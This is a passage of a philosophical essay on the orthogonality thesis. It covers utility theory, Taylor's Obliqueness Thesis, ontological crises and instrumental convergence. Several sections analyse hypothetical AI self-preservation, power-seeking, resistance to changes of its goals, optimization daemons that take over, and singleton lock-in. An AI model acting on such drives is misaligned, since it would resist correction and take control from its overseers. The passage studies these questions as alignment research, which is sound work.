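The second realist essay and Sekatskaya both suggest that moral knowledge could make good values more likely without guaranteeing them. Dung discusses the philosopher Peter Railton's similar hypothesis that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to ethically relevant facts may depend on each other. If so, it might be hard to remove an AI's moral sense without damaging its general intelligence. Railton doesn't claim that every superintelligence would be moral, and weak orthogonality could still be true if he is right. But strong orthogonality would be false if immoral goals always made an agent less capable, and statistical independence would be false if moral goals were more common among cleverer agents.

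Häggström describes another possibility, which he credits to Armstrong, in which an AI's goal moves through the space of all possible goals and ends at one of a moderate number of endpoints, depending on where it started. Orthogonality would allow almost any endpoint, while the Tall Order would allow only one, apart from any tiebreakers. With a moderate number of endpoints, the AI's makers could not choose any goal they liked, but they could try to start it near a good one.

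Or perhaps moral knowledge motivates only those who already care about being moral. A commenter on the 2023 essay gave the example of a child who steals without realising how much it hurts the victim. The child may stop after learning this, but a psychopath would not. Hume and conditional internalists could both accept this position, which is compatible with weak and strong orthogonality. It implies that greater intelligence would help an AI with roughly good intentions act on them better, but would not reform an AI that had none.

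People might also give an AI the goal of doing whatever is right. The AI would then already want to act on the moral truth, so Häggström's third premise would be unnecessary and Hume's view would be no obstacle. There would still have to be moral truths that the AI could learn, and its makers would need a reliable way to give it this goal rather than, say, the goal of doing what people call right. AIs with this goal might all come to agree, but that would not affect an AI with a different goal, such as making paperclips.

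Such an AI would not necessarily be good for humans either. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically the best outcome, and Bentham's Bulldog writes that if it were objectively good to kill us, "then we should be killed". Häggström recalls a case from Bostrom's *Superintelligence* in which the true morality is to maximize pleasure. A superintelligence that acted on it would convert all the matter it could reach into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram, which is very unlikely to be human brains. Bostrom suggested a compromise: the AI would leave the Milky Way to humans and convert the other hundred billion galaxies. But an AI whose only goal was to do what is right would have no reason to spare the Milky Way, so its makers would have to add that exception to its goal.

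## What rationality and growing knowledge do to goals

Even if no moral truth compels an AI, the need to be consistent might restrict what it can want. Geraschenko and the supporters of orthogonality already agreed that consistency rules out circular preferences. For example, an agent might prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, and be willing to pay $1 for any swap that gets it something it prefers. If it starts with C, it will pay $1 to swap C for B, $1 to swap B for A, and $1 to swap A for C. It then has C again, is $3 poorer, and would make the same trades again. Philosophers call this a money pump. Such an agent is unlikely to stay powerful, because anyone who offers it the right trades can take everything it owns.

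The argument has gaps. An agent that foresaw all three trades might refuse the first. And a woman who pays to travel from home to the beach, then to the mountains, then home again has also spent money to end up where she began, but she isn't irrational, because she wanted the trip. Whether someone's preferences are circular therefore depends on what counts as an outcome, which matters for more than money pumps.

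### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published a theorem about agents that choose between gambles. It applies to any agent whose preferences meet four conditions:

1. Given any two gambles, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent.
2. Its preferences do not go round in circles.
3. If it prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to it as B.
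4. Mixing the same third gamble into two others, in the same proportion, does not change which of the two it prefers.

Such an agent chooses as if it were maximizing the expected value of a utility function. Suppose the agent prefers a paperclip to a staple, and a staple to a pin. We can assign the pin a utility of 0 and the paperclip a utility of 1. If the agent is indifferent between a staple and a 70 per cent chance of a paperclip, with a pin otherwise, then the staple's utility must be 0.7. As Abram Demski notes in *Probability Is Real, and Value Is Complex*, multiplying all the utilities by a positive number or adding a constant to them makes no difference. Utilities of 0, 70 and 100 would describe the same agent, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit readings can describe the same temperature.

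The theorem does not specify which utility function an agent should have, so an agent that likes pins best can meet all four conditions. Consistency can rule out most patterns of preference without ruling out any goal. For example, the four goals of survival, knowledge, paperclips and human welfare form six pairs, so there are 2^6 = 64 ways to prefer one goal to the other in every pair. Only 24 of these avoid circular preferences, and each goal comes top in six of the 24. With ten goals there are about 35 trillion patterns. About 3.6 million of them, or one in ten million, avoid circular preferences, and each goal comes top in a tenth of those.

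An inevitabilist who thinks that rationality alone will lead every AI to the same goal therefore needs a stronger idea of rationality than this one. But the theorem doesn't establish orthogonality either, because it shows only that a preference for paperclips is consistent. There might be other reasons why no intelligent agent could have it.

### Agents that grow into consistency

Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, proposed the Obliqueness Thesis in 2024. It rejects both strong orthogonality and diagonality, an idea Taylor takes from the philosopher Nick Land. Taylor argues that agents do not tend to divide neatly into beliefs, which converge as the agent becomes more intelligent, and values, which stay the same. Much of a mind's contents change with further thought but never converge on something all minds share. Taylor offers several informal arguments for this and does not claim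 to prove it.

Taylor first argues that being rational takes a lot of computation. Fifty yes-or-no decisions allow about 10^15 possible plans, too many for an agent of modest intelligence to compare. Weak agents therefore have to rely on habits and rules of thumb, and their preferences will usually be inconsistent. Highly intelligent agents will be much closer to von Neumann and Morgenstern's ideal, partly because agents that fall short of it can be exploited through money pumps. Taylor concludes that some combinations of intelligence and values are awkward, such as a dim agent with perfectly consistent preferences or a brilliant one with circular preferences.

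This is a good objection to statistical independence. It also has some force against Bostrom's statement of orthogonality, which covers every level of intelligence, though he made an exception for minds too simple to hold a complicated goal. It has less force against Arbital's version, which is about highly intelligent agents and goals that give each outcome a score. The objection is also mostly about the form of an agent's preferences. A teapot collector whose choices become more consistent may still want teapots and just get better at collecting them.

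Taylor gives examples in which intelligence affects what an agent values. An animal with a very simple brain is unlikely to be social, so it is unlikely to have the values of a social animal, and a creature that can't do mathematics won't care about elegant proofs. These examples show that some values require a certain amount of intelligence, but not that an agent with more intelligence than that would have to give up simpler values.

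### Trading beliefs against values

Taylor next argues that beliefs and values are partly interchangeable. Suppose a farmer thinks a wet year and a dry year are equally likely. Rice would be worth 10 to her in a wet year and nothing in a dry one, while wheat would be worth 4 in a wet year and 5 in a dry one. Rice has an expected value of 5 and wheat has 4.5, so she plants rice.

Now raise her probability of a wet year to 2/3, lower that of a dry year to 1/3, and halve the value of everything that happens in a wet year. Rice is now worth 2/3 × 5 + 1/3 × 0, or about 3.3, and wheat is worth 2/3 × 2 + 1/3 × 5, which is 3. She still plants rice. The same thing happens with any crop. If it is worth x in a wet year and y in a dry one, its new expected value is

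2/3 × x/2 + 1/3 × y = 2/3 × (x/2 + y/2)

which is always two-thirds of the old one. The farmer's choices will therefore never reveal which of the two descriptions is true of her.

Taylor writes the modified utility as a function of the outcome alone, but the formula divides by a number that depends on the world. That works only if each outcome includes which world it happened in. Suppose instead that the farmer cares only whether her barn is full at the end of the year. Halving the value of a wet year would then give the same full barn two different values.

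No other set of values for full and empty barns would solve the problem. Suppose one crop fills the barn only in a wet year and another only in a dry year. The original farmer is indifferent between them. If she came to think a wet year was twice as likely as a dry one, she would prefer the wet-year crop, provided she liked a full barn better than an empty one. She could stay indifferent only if she didn't care whether the barn was full, and then she would no longer choose a crop that always filled it over one that never did.

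The formula is correct if the outcome includes the weather, so that a full barn can have one value after a wet year and another after a dry year. Theorists disagree about whether to allow this. The statistician Leonard Savage assigned probabilities to states of the world and utilities to consequences, treating the two as different kinds of thing. *Values and consequences in economics and quantum mechanics* argues that this separation does little technical harm as long as the consequences include everything the agent might care about. Demski says that Savage's axioms can rule out such trades, but considers that "cheating". He prefers the theory of Richard Jeffrey and Ethan Bolker, which assigns both a probability and a value to the same events.

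Demski's example shows how strange the alternative descriptions can become. A traveller can go left or right, and there are two equally likely worlds. In the first, the left path leads to a golden city worth 1 and the right path to bandit country worth −1. In the second, the left path leads to a swamp worth −0.5 and the right path to a pleasant village worth 0.5. On average, going left is therefore worth 0.25 and going right is worth −0.25.

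Demski plots each event's probability on one axis and its probability times its value on the other, then rotates the plot by 30 degrees. The traveller still goes left. But in the new description, going left is evidence of being in the world where the left path leads to the swamp, even though the traveller's choice has no influence on which world they are in. Demski calls this a counterintuitive fact about the theory. If we know that the path and the world are independent, we have a reason to prefer the original description.

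Taylor argues that strong orthogonality is unlikely to hold for values because it is unlikely to hold for beliefs, which obviously change as an agent learns. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument about consistency, and it does seem weak. Wanting a full barn, but only half as much after rain, is a different and more complicated goal than wanting a full barn. And even if an observer could describe an agent in two ways, the agent's beliefs and goals need not be mixed inside it. In the AIXI-like agents that Wyeth and Hutter describe, the goal has its own place in the formula, and nothing the agent learns changes it.

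Taylor has a better point about Arbital's story in which aliens pay people to make paperclips. The story replaces an odd desire with an odd belief, and so relies on the trade Taylor describes. A cleverer person would also revise their beliefs about which aliens were honest and what the aliens would accept as a paperclip, and might behave differently as a result. But only the means would change, because the person would still want whatever they had meant to buy with the money.

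### Beliefs that never fully settle

Taylor's third argument uses logical induction, a theory of uncertainty about mathematics that Taylor helped develop. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) describes an algorithm that assigns a probability to every statement in a formal language and revises these probabilities as it runs. Each probability is treated as the price of a share that is worth $1 if the statement is true and nothing if it is false. A slow theorem-prover runs in the background, and simple programs buy and sell the shares. The algorithm must set its prices so that no reasonably fast program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited amount of money.

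If the market priced "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, for example, a program could buy one share a day. Once the theorem-prover had proved the statement, each new share would bring a certain profit of 50 cents. The algorithm must avoid such losses, so it has to learn. If a simple rule generates true statements that are hard to prove, the algorithm eventually learns to give each new one a high probability long before the theorem-prover proves it. If a digit of pi is too far along to calculate and follows no apparent pattern, the algorithm gives a probability of about 10 per cent that the digit is a 7.

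Garrabrant and colleagues prove that each of the probabilities approaches a limit, which is 1 for a provable statement and 0 for one that can be disproved. Some statements can be neither proved nor disproved, such as Euclid's parallel postulate when only the other axioms of geometry are assumed. The limit for such a statement is strictly between 0 and 1. It can't be 0 because, if the price fell all the way to zero, a program with $1 to spend could buy a share for 50 cents when the price dropped below 50 cents, another for 25 cents when it dropped below 25 cents, and so on. The program would end up with an unlimited number of shares for a total of $1, and nothing could ever prove them worthless.

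A share in an unprovable statement can still be worth something. *Betting on what is neither verifiable nor falsifiable* (2024) explains that a market that paid out only on proofs would really be a market in what is provable. Garrabrant and colleagues avoid this by valuing shares according to the worlds that are still logically consistent with what the theorem-prover has found. The parallel postulate, for example, is true in some of these worlds and false in others.

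Different versions of the algorithm can therefore think forever and still disagree. One might settle on a probability of 0.3 for the parallel postulate and another on 0.8. Taylor takes this as evidence against diagonality, at least for beliefs. But thinking still constrains these probabilities. Given the other axioms, the parallel postulate is equivalent to the claim that the angles of every triangle add up to 180 degrees. If the algorithm priced the postulate at 30 cents and the triangle claim at 60, a program could buy shares in the postulate, sell shares in the triangle claim and make 30 cents on each pair. The algorithm must eventually give both statements the same probability, though logic does not determine what that probability should be.

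These beliefs are what Taylor means by "oblique", since they neither stay fixed nor all converge on one answer. It is hard to know in advance which statements will turn out to be unprovable, so nobody can simply separate out the beliefs about them and call those values. Taylor suggests adding symbols for utility to the language, so that the algorithm can form beliefs about how good various outcomes are. It would then revise these beliefs as it found connections between them, just as it does with geometry.

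Whether values behave like this depends on the agent's design. If the utility symbol has no definition, the algorithm's estimates of utility will depend partly on its starting point. If its designers add an axiom defining utility as the number of paperclips, those estimates will converge on the paperclip count wherever the algorithm can prove that count. Garrabrant and colleagues point out that their algorithm doesn't make decisions and is far too inefficient to use, so it gives only indirect evidence about agents with goals.

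One could also object that strong orthogonality already allows for the difficulty of the goal. If the best way to make paperclips depends on an unprovable statement, an AI that aliens pay to make them has the same problem as one that wants them for their own sake. Taylor can reply that two AIs with the same goal might then act differently forever, because they had settled on different probabilities. To make an AI act as people would wish, its makers would then have to give it suitable starting beliefs as well as human values.

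Taylor also warns about designs that do separate a goal from the rest of the mind. If such a system searches through enough programs for one that predicts well, it might find one that has its own aims and takes over. Researchers call these programs optimization daemons. In a logical inductor, for example, a trading program might manipulate prices to influence the outside world. If Taylor is right, a separate goal could be hard to protect. But Taylor gives no reason why the daemons would all have the same aims, so the argument doesn't support strong inevitability.

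### Phlogiston, diamonds and paperclips

An agent usually expresses its goals in terms of its ontology, its inventory of what exists. If it learns that the inventory is wrong, it may no longer know what it wants. This is called an ontological crisis.

Suppose someone built an AI in 1750, when chemists still believed that burning fuel released phlogiston, and gave it the goal of having as much phlogiston as possible. The AI then discovers that burning things take in oxygen and that phlogiston doesn't exist. It could respond in several ways, and chemistry doesn't determine which is right. It could conclude that it has nothing left to pursue. It could decide that it had used "phlogiston" to mean whatever makes things burn, and stockpile coal. Or it could decide that the release of phlogiston into the air was what had mattered, and burn the coal.

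Unlike phlogiston, paperclips exist, but neither is a basic ingredient of physics. Geraschenko asked whether a paperclip maximizer might loosen its definition of a paperclip once it learned that static electricity can attract sheets of paper. Yudkowsky thought the same answer applied to phlogiston and paperclips, and referred him to a thought experiment about diamonds.

Arbital's *Ontology identification problem* presents a thought experiment about an AI with unlimited computing power, built to make as much diamond as possible. Its makers define diamond as carbon atoms each bonded to four others. They know about atoms but nothing smaller, so they build the AI to consider only universes in which atoms are fundamental. When it sees the results of quantum experiments, it can't conclude that atoms have parts. The simplest explanation available to it is that a gigantic computer, made of truly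 fundamental atoms, is simulating quantum physics and controlling what the AI's camera shows. The AI would then try to increase the amount of diamond outside the simulation, with unpredictable effects on what it does in our universe.

This AI assigns zero probability to universes made of quarks. Arbital notes that it would behave exactly the same way if it believed in such universes but didn't care what happened in them. This is an extreme case of how different combinations of beliefs and values can produce the same behavior.

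A more sensible AI would decide that a carbon atom is a nucleus with six protons, and keep making diamonds. But the article doesn't offer even a candidate formula for doing this in general. There would also be borderline cases, such as carbon-14, which has six protons but two more neutrons than ordinary carbon. The original goal doesn't settle whether a diamond made of carbon-14 counts, because the people who wrote the goal didn't know about neutrons.

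Unlike paperclips, phlogiston fails Arbital's test of whether a goal is tractable. If aliens offered a fortune for phlogiston, nobody could earn it unless the aliens agreed to accept something else. An agent that stops wanting phlogiston therefore doesn't contradict weak orthogonality, which covers only tractable goals. In *The Orthogonality Thesis & Ontological Crises*, Gillis argues more broadly that some utility functions do not coherently map onto the physics of our universe. A mind with such a utility function could not achieve its aims, and Gillis thinks it would barely count as a mind. Physics therefore narrows the range of possible minds, though Gillis acknowledges that Bostrom and Yudkowsky have readily admitted this.

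### De Blanc's corridor

*Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) proposed a way to carry a goal from an old ontology to a new one. It considered simple models of the world with a finite number of states. Each model gives the probability that an action will move the agent from one state to another, and the probability of what the agent will see in each state. The method uses two maps, one that translates states of the new model into states of the old one and another that translates them back. With good maps, the agent can predict what will happen in either model by translating into the other, working out the result there, and translating it back. De Blanc measured the prediction errors with a standard formula for the difference between two probability distributions, and used a computer to search for the maps with the smallest total error.

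In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four places to stand, and it wants to stand at the right-hand end. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. It then discovers that the corridor has five places. In the best translation that de Blanc's program found in ten attempts, each end of the new corridor corresponds to the same end of the old one. The new second and fourth places correspond to the old second and third, and the new middle place corresponds about equally to both of those old places. The agent therefore still wants to stand at the right-hand end, as one would hope.

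But suppose the agent had wanted to stand one step from the right-hand end, in the old third place. By the same translation, the new fourth place is worth 1 and the new middle place is worth about 0.5. The agent used to value only one place and now values two. It hasn't made a mistake, because the old corridor had no middle place and the old goal didn't cover one.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc and meant it to start discussion of the subject. The method works only for a certain class of models and requires too much computation for large ones, and he left open what to do when the agent's sensors change. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) takes a different approach, in which the designers describe the things the agent should care about and the agent looks for whatever matches the description in the model it learns. This avoids translating one complete model into another, but it requires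 assumptions about what the world contains, since a description of something like phlogiston, which doesn't exist, would match nothing or several things.

Taylor finds such solutions unsatisfying for a deeper reason. Ideally, the new ontology would agree with the old one and only add detail, as a street map adds detail to a map of the main roads. But Einstein's physics doesn't just add detail to Newton's, so any translation between them has to warp something. Choosing the translation that warps things least, as de Blanc did, requires a way to measure the warping. Taylor thinks the choice of measure is more like a preference than something rationality could settle.

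Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* reaches a similar conclusion about rationality, but is more optimistic about goals. It imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that heat is only the disordered motion of particles. They could despair because the universe contains no real heat, or they could decide that this motion is what heat always was and go on valuing it. The article recommends going on valuing it as a default. But someone who had lost all interest in warmth would be just as consistent as someone who valued moving particles, so a confused person can't choose between the two by trying to be consistent. Some cases are less clear. If people had valued the heat of chilli peppers and the heat of a fire as one thing, and then learned that they were different, they would have to decide whether they still valued both.

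Taylor argues that ontological crises make values correlate with intelligence, because more intelligent agents have more accurate ontologies and must express their goals in different terms. Paperclips, for example, seem a natural thing to want at roughly human-level intelligence but a less natural one far above it. This would count against strong orthogonality if the goal of making paperclips became harder to hold as the agent learned more physics.

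It is not obvious how much harder it would become for an AI to recognise a paperclip as its knowledge grew. Engineers who know quantum mechanics can still recognise one, because they use different descriptions for different purposes, such as wings when they design an aeroplane and atoms when they do chemistry. Arbital predicts that a realistic AI would do the same, though nobody had worked out how it should combine the descriptions. An AI that aliens paid to make paperclips would also have to decide what counted as one, but it could, at least in principle, find out what the aliens would pay for. An AI that wanted paperclips for their own sake might have no such fact to discover.

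### Symmetries

Taylor also argues that people who think harder about their values notice symmetries and change their values to fit. For instance, someone might believe that they will be the same person tomorrow only if they are made of the same atoms, then give up this belief on learning that physics makes no distinction between atoms of the same kind. Others decide that they have been far too cautious about small bets, because no plausible utility function would justify so much caution. Taylor does not defend these conclusions, but says that they are more popular among people who have thought a lot about the subject.

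Taylor offers no survey to support this, and people who already like tidy principles may be more inclined to study such questions. Some of the changes could also be changes in belief rather than goals. A person who wants to survive and learns that survival does not depend on particular atoms may still want exactly what they wanted before. Taylor doubts that this explains all such changes.

Geraschenko likewise expected an understanding of symmetry to rule out some goals. It might well rule out a desire for paperclips that contain one particular iron atom, if there is no fact about which atom that is. But an agent can treat a paperclip in Paris the same as one on Mars and still care only about paperclips. For symmetry to lead it to care about human welfare, it would need a reason to think that people and paperclips are alike in some way that matters to it.

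### How much of orthogonality survives

Most of this is compatible with weak orthogonality. Taylor thinks something like a paperclip maximizer seems possible, and gives that as a reason to reject diagonality. Even if most minds changed their goals as they learned, for each tractable goal there could still be an unusual mind that kept it. Taylor does suggest that some goals may be incompatible with any realistic ontology. Such goals would threaten weak orthogonality if people could still pursue them for money, but neither phlogiston nor paperclips is clearly an example.

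The arguments work better against the idea that an agent's intelligence can increase while everything else about it stays the same. Learning can force an agent to reinterpret its goal, and consistency does not determine the new interpretation. Taylor adds that human brains don't seem to have separate parts for beliefs and values, but accepts that this doesn't rule out orthogonality for superintelligences.

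How much values would change is unclear. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values are "3 degrees off", or almost diagonal, but admits that it is unclear what question this answers. One reader guessed 60 degrees. Neither figure is based on a defined measure. Goals have no natural order from which to draw an angle, and even if they did, the angle would depend on the units. Doubling a graph's vertical scale, for example, turns a 45-degree line into one of about 63 degrees.

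The size of the change matters to anyone trying to build an AI that shares human values. A critic of the thesis wrote that alignment seems as important as ever if superintelligences can end up with different values, only some of which people could accept. Taylor answered that people would have less influence than this suggests, since a superintelligence could hold at best a translation of what they want, and added that aligning one with the values people already have is probably impossible. In Armstrong's terms, that impossibility is a form of incompleteness. The critic thought it too early to give up on a good translation, because nobody has shown that a general method for moving goals between ontologies is impossible.

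## What competition and efficiency do to goals

An AI could understand its goal, have no reason to give it up, and still lose to rivals that wanted something else. If the winners always wanted the same thing, the surviving AIs would share the same values, even though no argument or discovery had changed any AI's mind. People who expect this usually think the winners will want power, or things that bring power, such as survival, resources and intelligence. Their view is a form of grim inevitability, and it starts from an observation that supporters of orthogonality also make.

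### Different goals, similar means

In 2008 the AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued that advanced AIs would have certain "basic drives", such as preserving themselves and acquiring resources, almost regardless of their other goals. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis extends this to anything that would improve an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

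The different final goals behind such shared means can stay hidden for a long time. A paperclip maximizer and an agent that wanted iron for its own sake might both collect iron for a million years. But once collecting more iron no longer helped, only the maximizer would turn its stock into paperclips.

The philosopher Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, worked out how much of this can be proved without knowing what an agent wants. The agent in his model moves through a branching series of choices and chance events that ends in one of a fixed number of outcomes, and it maximizes expected utility. To represent ignorance of its goals, he draws its utility function at random. The draw favours no outcome over another and allows any utility function except one that gives every outcome the same utility. He counts an agent as more powerful if it can bring about a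 wider range of "lotteries", which are sets of probabilities for the outcomes.

Tarsney proves that an agent with a random utility function is more likely to take the first of two paths if it offers every lottery (a probability distribution over outcomes) that the second does and some more. The agent can't do worse on the first path, and for some utility functions it does better. If the new lotteries surround the old ones, the agent can always shift a little probability from an outcome it likes less to one it likes more. It will then choose the first path with probability 1, and will even accept a small risk to reach it. Survival roughly fits the first case, because a destroyed agent has only one lottery left, and it could have had much the same one by staying alive and doing nothing.

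The philosopher Gallow doubts that power is a convergent goal, though he accepts that some other goals are. Tarsney quotes Gallow's complaint that certain definitions of power make the claim true but uninteresting. If "power" means the ability to pursue one's ends effectively without giving anything up, every agent has a use for it. Tarsney replies that his results also show what agents would risk for power. But he concedes that real choices rarely fit his first two definitions, because most options open some possibilities and close others.

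He therefore tried looser definitions, which compare how wide a range of lotteries an agent can reach and ignore which outcomes those lotteries favour. Under one of these, a random agent is still more likely to choose power. But he also proved that no such definition can rank every pair of options. Suppose an agent faces four possible outcomes and must choose between two paths. The first lets it rule out any one outcome, leaving the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise any one outcome to a probability of 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. If the agent is easy to please, valuing three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0, it expects 1 from the first path and 5/6 from the second. If it is hard to please, valuing only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0, it expects 1/3 from the first and 1/2 from the second. Which path a random agent is more likely to take therefore depends on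 which kind of agent is more common.

The prediction is strongest for an AI with a good chance of near-absolute power, because an agent that could bring about almost any outcome could choose the one it most prefers. Tarsney thinks instrumental convergence may be of relatively little use for predicting what AIs will do in a world of many rivals, where even the strongest has no realistic chance of such power and trying to get it is dangerous. He adds that AIs might also be averse to seeking power.

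None of this supports inevitabilism, because Tarsney's agents seek power even though their final goals are drawn from the full range of possibilities. An inevitabilist still needs some process that turns a shared means, such as power, into a shared final goal.

### The drive to greater intelligence

Nick Land, the philosopher whose idea of diagonality Taylor rejects, thinks there is such a process. *Of Machines and Monkeys* quotes his post "Against Orthogonality", in which he describes the orthogonality thesis as the claim that "values are transcendent in relation to intelligence", meaning that they come from outside it. Land rejects this claim and points out that even "the orthogonalists" admit that some values, Omohundro's drives, belong to advanced intelligence itself.

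Land goes much further than Omohundro. He holds that these drives are the only final goals that matter, and that the most important is the drive to become more intelligent. An AI devoted to improving its own intelligence will, he argues, outcompete any AI held back by another goal. He doesn't expect this to go well for humans, but he thinks the objection that it would doom them expresses fear and is not an argument.

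One of his reasons is that nature has never produced a final value except by exaggerating an instrumental one. Animals needed food to survive, for example, and their descendants enjoy eating for its own sake. This may well be true, but evolution has produced many different final values this way. Animals also needed these values for a reason that may not apply to a superintelligence. A mouse needs an appetite because it can't work out how many calories it needs to raise a litter, whereas an AI that can work out how much iron it needs has less use for a craving for iron.

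Land also argues that nothing becomes intelligent unless it is driven to think, and concludes that a mind can't be brilliant while it serves a fixed, unthinking goal. But a medical student can study hard for ten years because she wants to cure her brother. She needs a strong desire to learn, and that desire can depend entirely on her wish to cure him. Land's defenders can answer that an agent like this will stop improving its mind when something else serves its goal better. That is true, but a paperclip maximizer would stop only when more intelligence no longer led to more paperclips, and by then it might have no rivals left.

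### The cost of a narrow goal

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, by the pseudonymous lumpenspace, tries to turn Land's claim into an argument about which agents survive. Lumpenspace argues that agents that value intelligence, keeping their options open and understanding the world have a "systematic Darwinian advantage" over agents that don't. Lumpenspace still accepts that brilliant paperclip maximizers are possible, that no argument can persuade every possible mind, and that an AI can understand human morality without adopting it.

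The argument begins with the work that a paperclip maximizer would have to do. It would need to:

- learn enough science and strategy to defeat everyone else;
- keep its idea of a paperclip coherent as its picture of the world changed;
- go on wanting paperclips after finding out that it wants them by accident;
- resist changes to itself that would make its motives more adaptive;
- defend itself against rivals that pursue power and intelligence directly.

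Lumpenspace thinks supporters of orthogonality assume that an advanced agent could keep a goal such as making paperclips without extra work. A paperclip is easy to recognise at human scale, but an agent that reasons about the whole of physics would have to keep translating between that and bits of bent wire. Lumpenspace calls this extra work an "alignment tax". In a ruthless contest, an agent that has to do it may lose to one that doesn't.

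Intelligence is useful in nearly every environment, including new ones, whereas a claw or a shell helps an animal in one kind. According to the essay, selection will therefore increasingly favour intelligence as competition goes on. An AI that merely filled the solar system with paperclips would have stopped improving, and better systems would overrun it.

Some of these disadvantages are more plausible than others. Giving up on understanding the world to keep a simple goal would certainly put an AI at a disadvantage, whether the AI or its maker made that choice. But any ambitious agent has to learn science and fend off rivals. Resisting changes to one's motives is a disadvantage only if other motives would work better, which is the point in dispute. The translation problem remains, and it applies to intelligence too. An agent that wants "more intelligence" has to decide what counts. It could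 become better at geometry or at predicting the weather, and it could improve one mind or build a million smaller ones. One reader of the essay remarked that there are infinitely many ways to have more intelligence. If so, AIs that all valued intelligence might still want very different things, and none of them would avoid the tax.

### Replies to the essay

The most common reply is that if more intelligence is the way to win, a paperclip maximizer will seek it as a means, just as eagerly as an agent that values it for its own sake. Lumpenspace calls this fair, but answers that it doesn't settle which motives will survive long reflection and unexpected changes. An agent that loves intelligence would never have too little of it, but one that seeks it only as a means could misjudge how much it needs.

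But valuing intelligence for its own sake could also be a handicap. Suppose two AIs are fighting over a planet, and each can spend its energy on more thinking or more defences. An agent that wants to win will think for as long as thinking helps and then build defences. An agent that values thinking for its own sake may think for too long. Selection favours whatever balance of the two wins, so it gives no special advantage to agents that value either one for its own sake.

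Some readers said that few people hold the claim the essay attacks, which is that an AI that reflects on itself and keeps improving will stay bound to some thin goal left over from training. One reader asked who had ever said this, since supporters of orthogonality have written a good deal about how goals can break when an agent's understanding changes. The reader also called it trivially false that every goal is equally likely to emerge from competition, and said that the orthogonality thesis is about what someone could build with a deep understanding of intelligence. Lumpenspace could cite the polls in *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* as evidence that some people do hold a claim about likelihood, but the polls don't show that anyone expects an AI to keep a thin goal forever.

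Another reader agreed that an AI would notice that its goal was an accident of training, but objected that it might not care. People know that their values are by-products of evolution and still care about them. The essay gives reasons why a goal might be a disadvantage, but no reason why an agent should abandon it just because it learns where the goal came from.

Another objection is that ants are very successful because they suit their surroundings, without needing to be clever. AIs could copy themselves using very few resources and adopt useful tricks from one another, so huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might defeat a few brilliant ones. Lumpenspace replied that ants are not competing to rule the universe, and that people could change the ants' environment faster than the ants could adapt. This is a fair description of what humans could do to ants, but it addresses which agents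 rule, while natural selection is about which agents survive. If simple copying machines did win, that would support a different kind of grim inevitability, in which the winners were good at multiplying and might not want anything.

Lumpenspace considers lock-in the strongest objection. An AI with a stupid goal might only need to win once, getting far enough ahead to control everything and stop anyone else from competing. People call such a ruler a singleton. Lumpenspace answers that it would still need intelligence to repair itself, watch for threats and control its descendants. In the comments, lumpenspace compared singletons to Rome and the British Empire, which dominated their worlds for a time and then declined.

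Those empires had rivals, however, and their rulers died and left power to people with other aims. A singleton might be able to copy its goal exactly into every successor. It would need intelligence to stay in control, but it could want that intelligence as a means of making paperclips. If it did waste five per cent of its effort on translating between physics and its paperclip goal, it would have no rival to take advantage. A commenter on Land's work made a similar point about selection in general, arguing that an immune system can keep infections from winning and that a world government could in principle decide where the future goes.

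*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* lists what would count against its view:

- more capable models perfectly keep the literal targets of their training as their understanding of the world changes;
- AIs that can modify themselves protect arbitrary goals without drifting towards a general pursuit of more options;
- agents that aim at intelligence routinely lose to agents with rigid, narrow targets in complex environments;
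- reflection does not tend to unsettle narrow goals, in people or in AIs;
- a singleton locks in a thin goal before selection can act.

Essays of this kind rarely include such a list, and it is useful. The third item would be fairly direct evidence about competition. The second would be hard to test, because a paperclip maximizer would also seek more options as a means to paperclips. The essay's main prediction, that winners will devote more and more of their behaviour to becoming more intelligent and capable, has the same problem, because Bostrom would predict it too. To tell the two views apart, researchers would have to find out what such an agent does when more intelligence no longer serves its original goal.

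The last item is different, because the essay says its view would then be much less comforting, even if it were true in the long run. An AI that would come to value intelligence only after a billion years could make a great many paperclips before then.

### Ways a goal could slow an agent down

In his comments on Arbital, Christiano had given more specific reasons why some goals might make an agent less efficient. He offered three examples of how strong orthogonality might fail, but didn't claim that any of them was true.

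The first concerns competition inside a single mind. A powerful agent might contain many processes, some of which are good at spreading themselves through the system. An agent with a particular goal would need constant effort to stop these processes from taking over. Any agent might need some of that effort just to behave competently, but one that only wanted to expand its own influence could skip the rest and let the competition change its character. Agents that cared least about what they became would then have an advantage, and Land's idea would be at least partly right.

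His second suggestion is about goals that refer to sensory signals. Some useful learning methods may work by trying to produce particular inputs, much as AIXI tries to collect reward. Directing such a method at something in the outside world, such as the health of a forest, might take a constant fraction of an agent's resources. An agent that wanted only a certain signal would not have to pay it. (Whether training produces AIs that want reward is a separate matter, which experiments can address.)

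The third is about how a large mind uses its goal. Strong orthogonality seems to require that most of an agent's thinking be independent of what it wants, so that the same machinery would serve any goal. Christiano doubted that this was possible at every scale. If a mind devotes one billionth of its storage to describing its goal, a million-bit goal fits only into parts of the mind that hold at least 10^15 bits, or about 125 terabytes. A 1,000-bit goal fits into parts a thousand times smaller, so it can guide behaviour on a much finer scale.

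An agent could avoid this by using a short pointer to a long goal. Christiano's example is an agent that wants whatever is written in a certain envelope. But the pointer might be longer than the simplest goals, and some part of the agent would have to open the envelope now and then.

All three suggestions show why Christiano thought most failures of orthogonality would be bad news. Human values are complicated, they are mostly about the outside world, and people don't want them to drift, so they would have all of these disadvantages. A desire for influence, or for a single number on a sensor, might have none. A desire for paperclips would fall in between, since paperclips are part of the outside world but fairly simple to describe.

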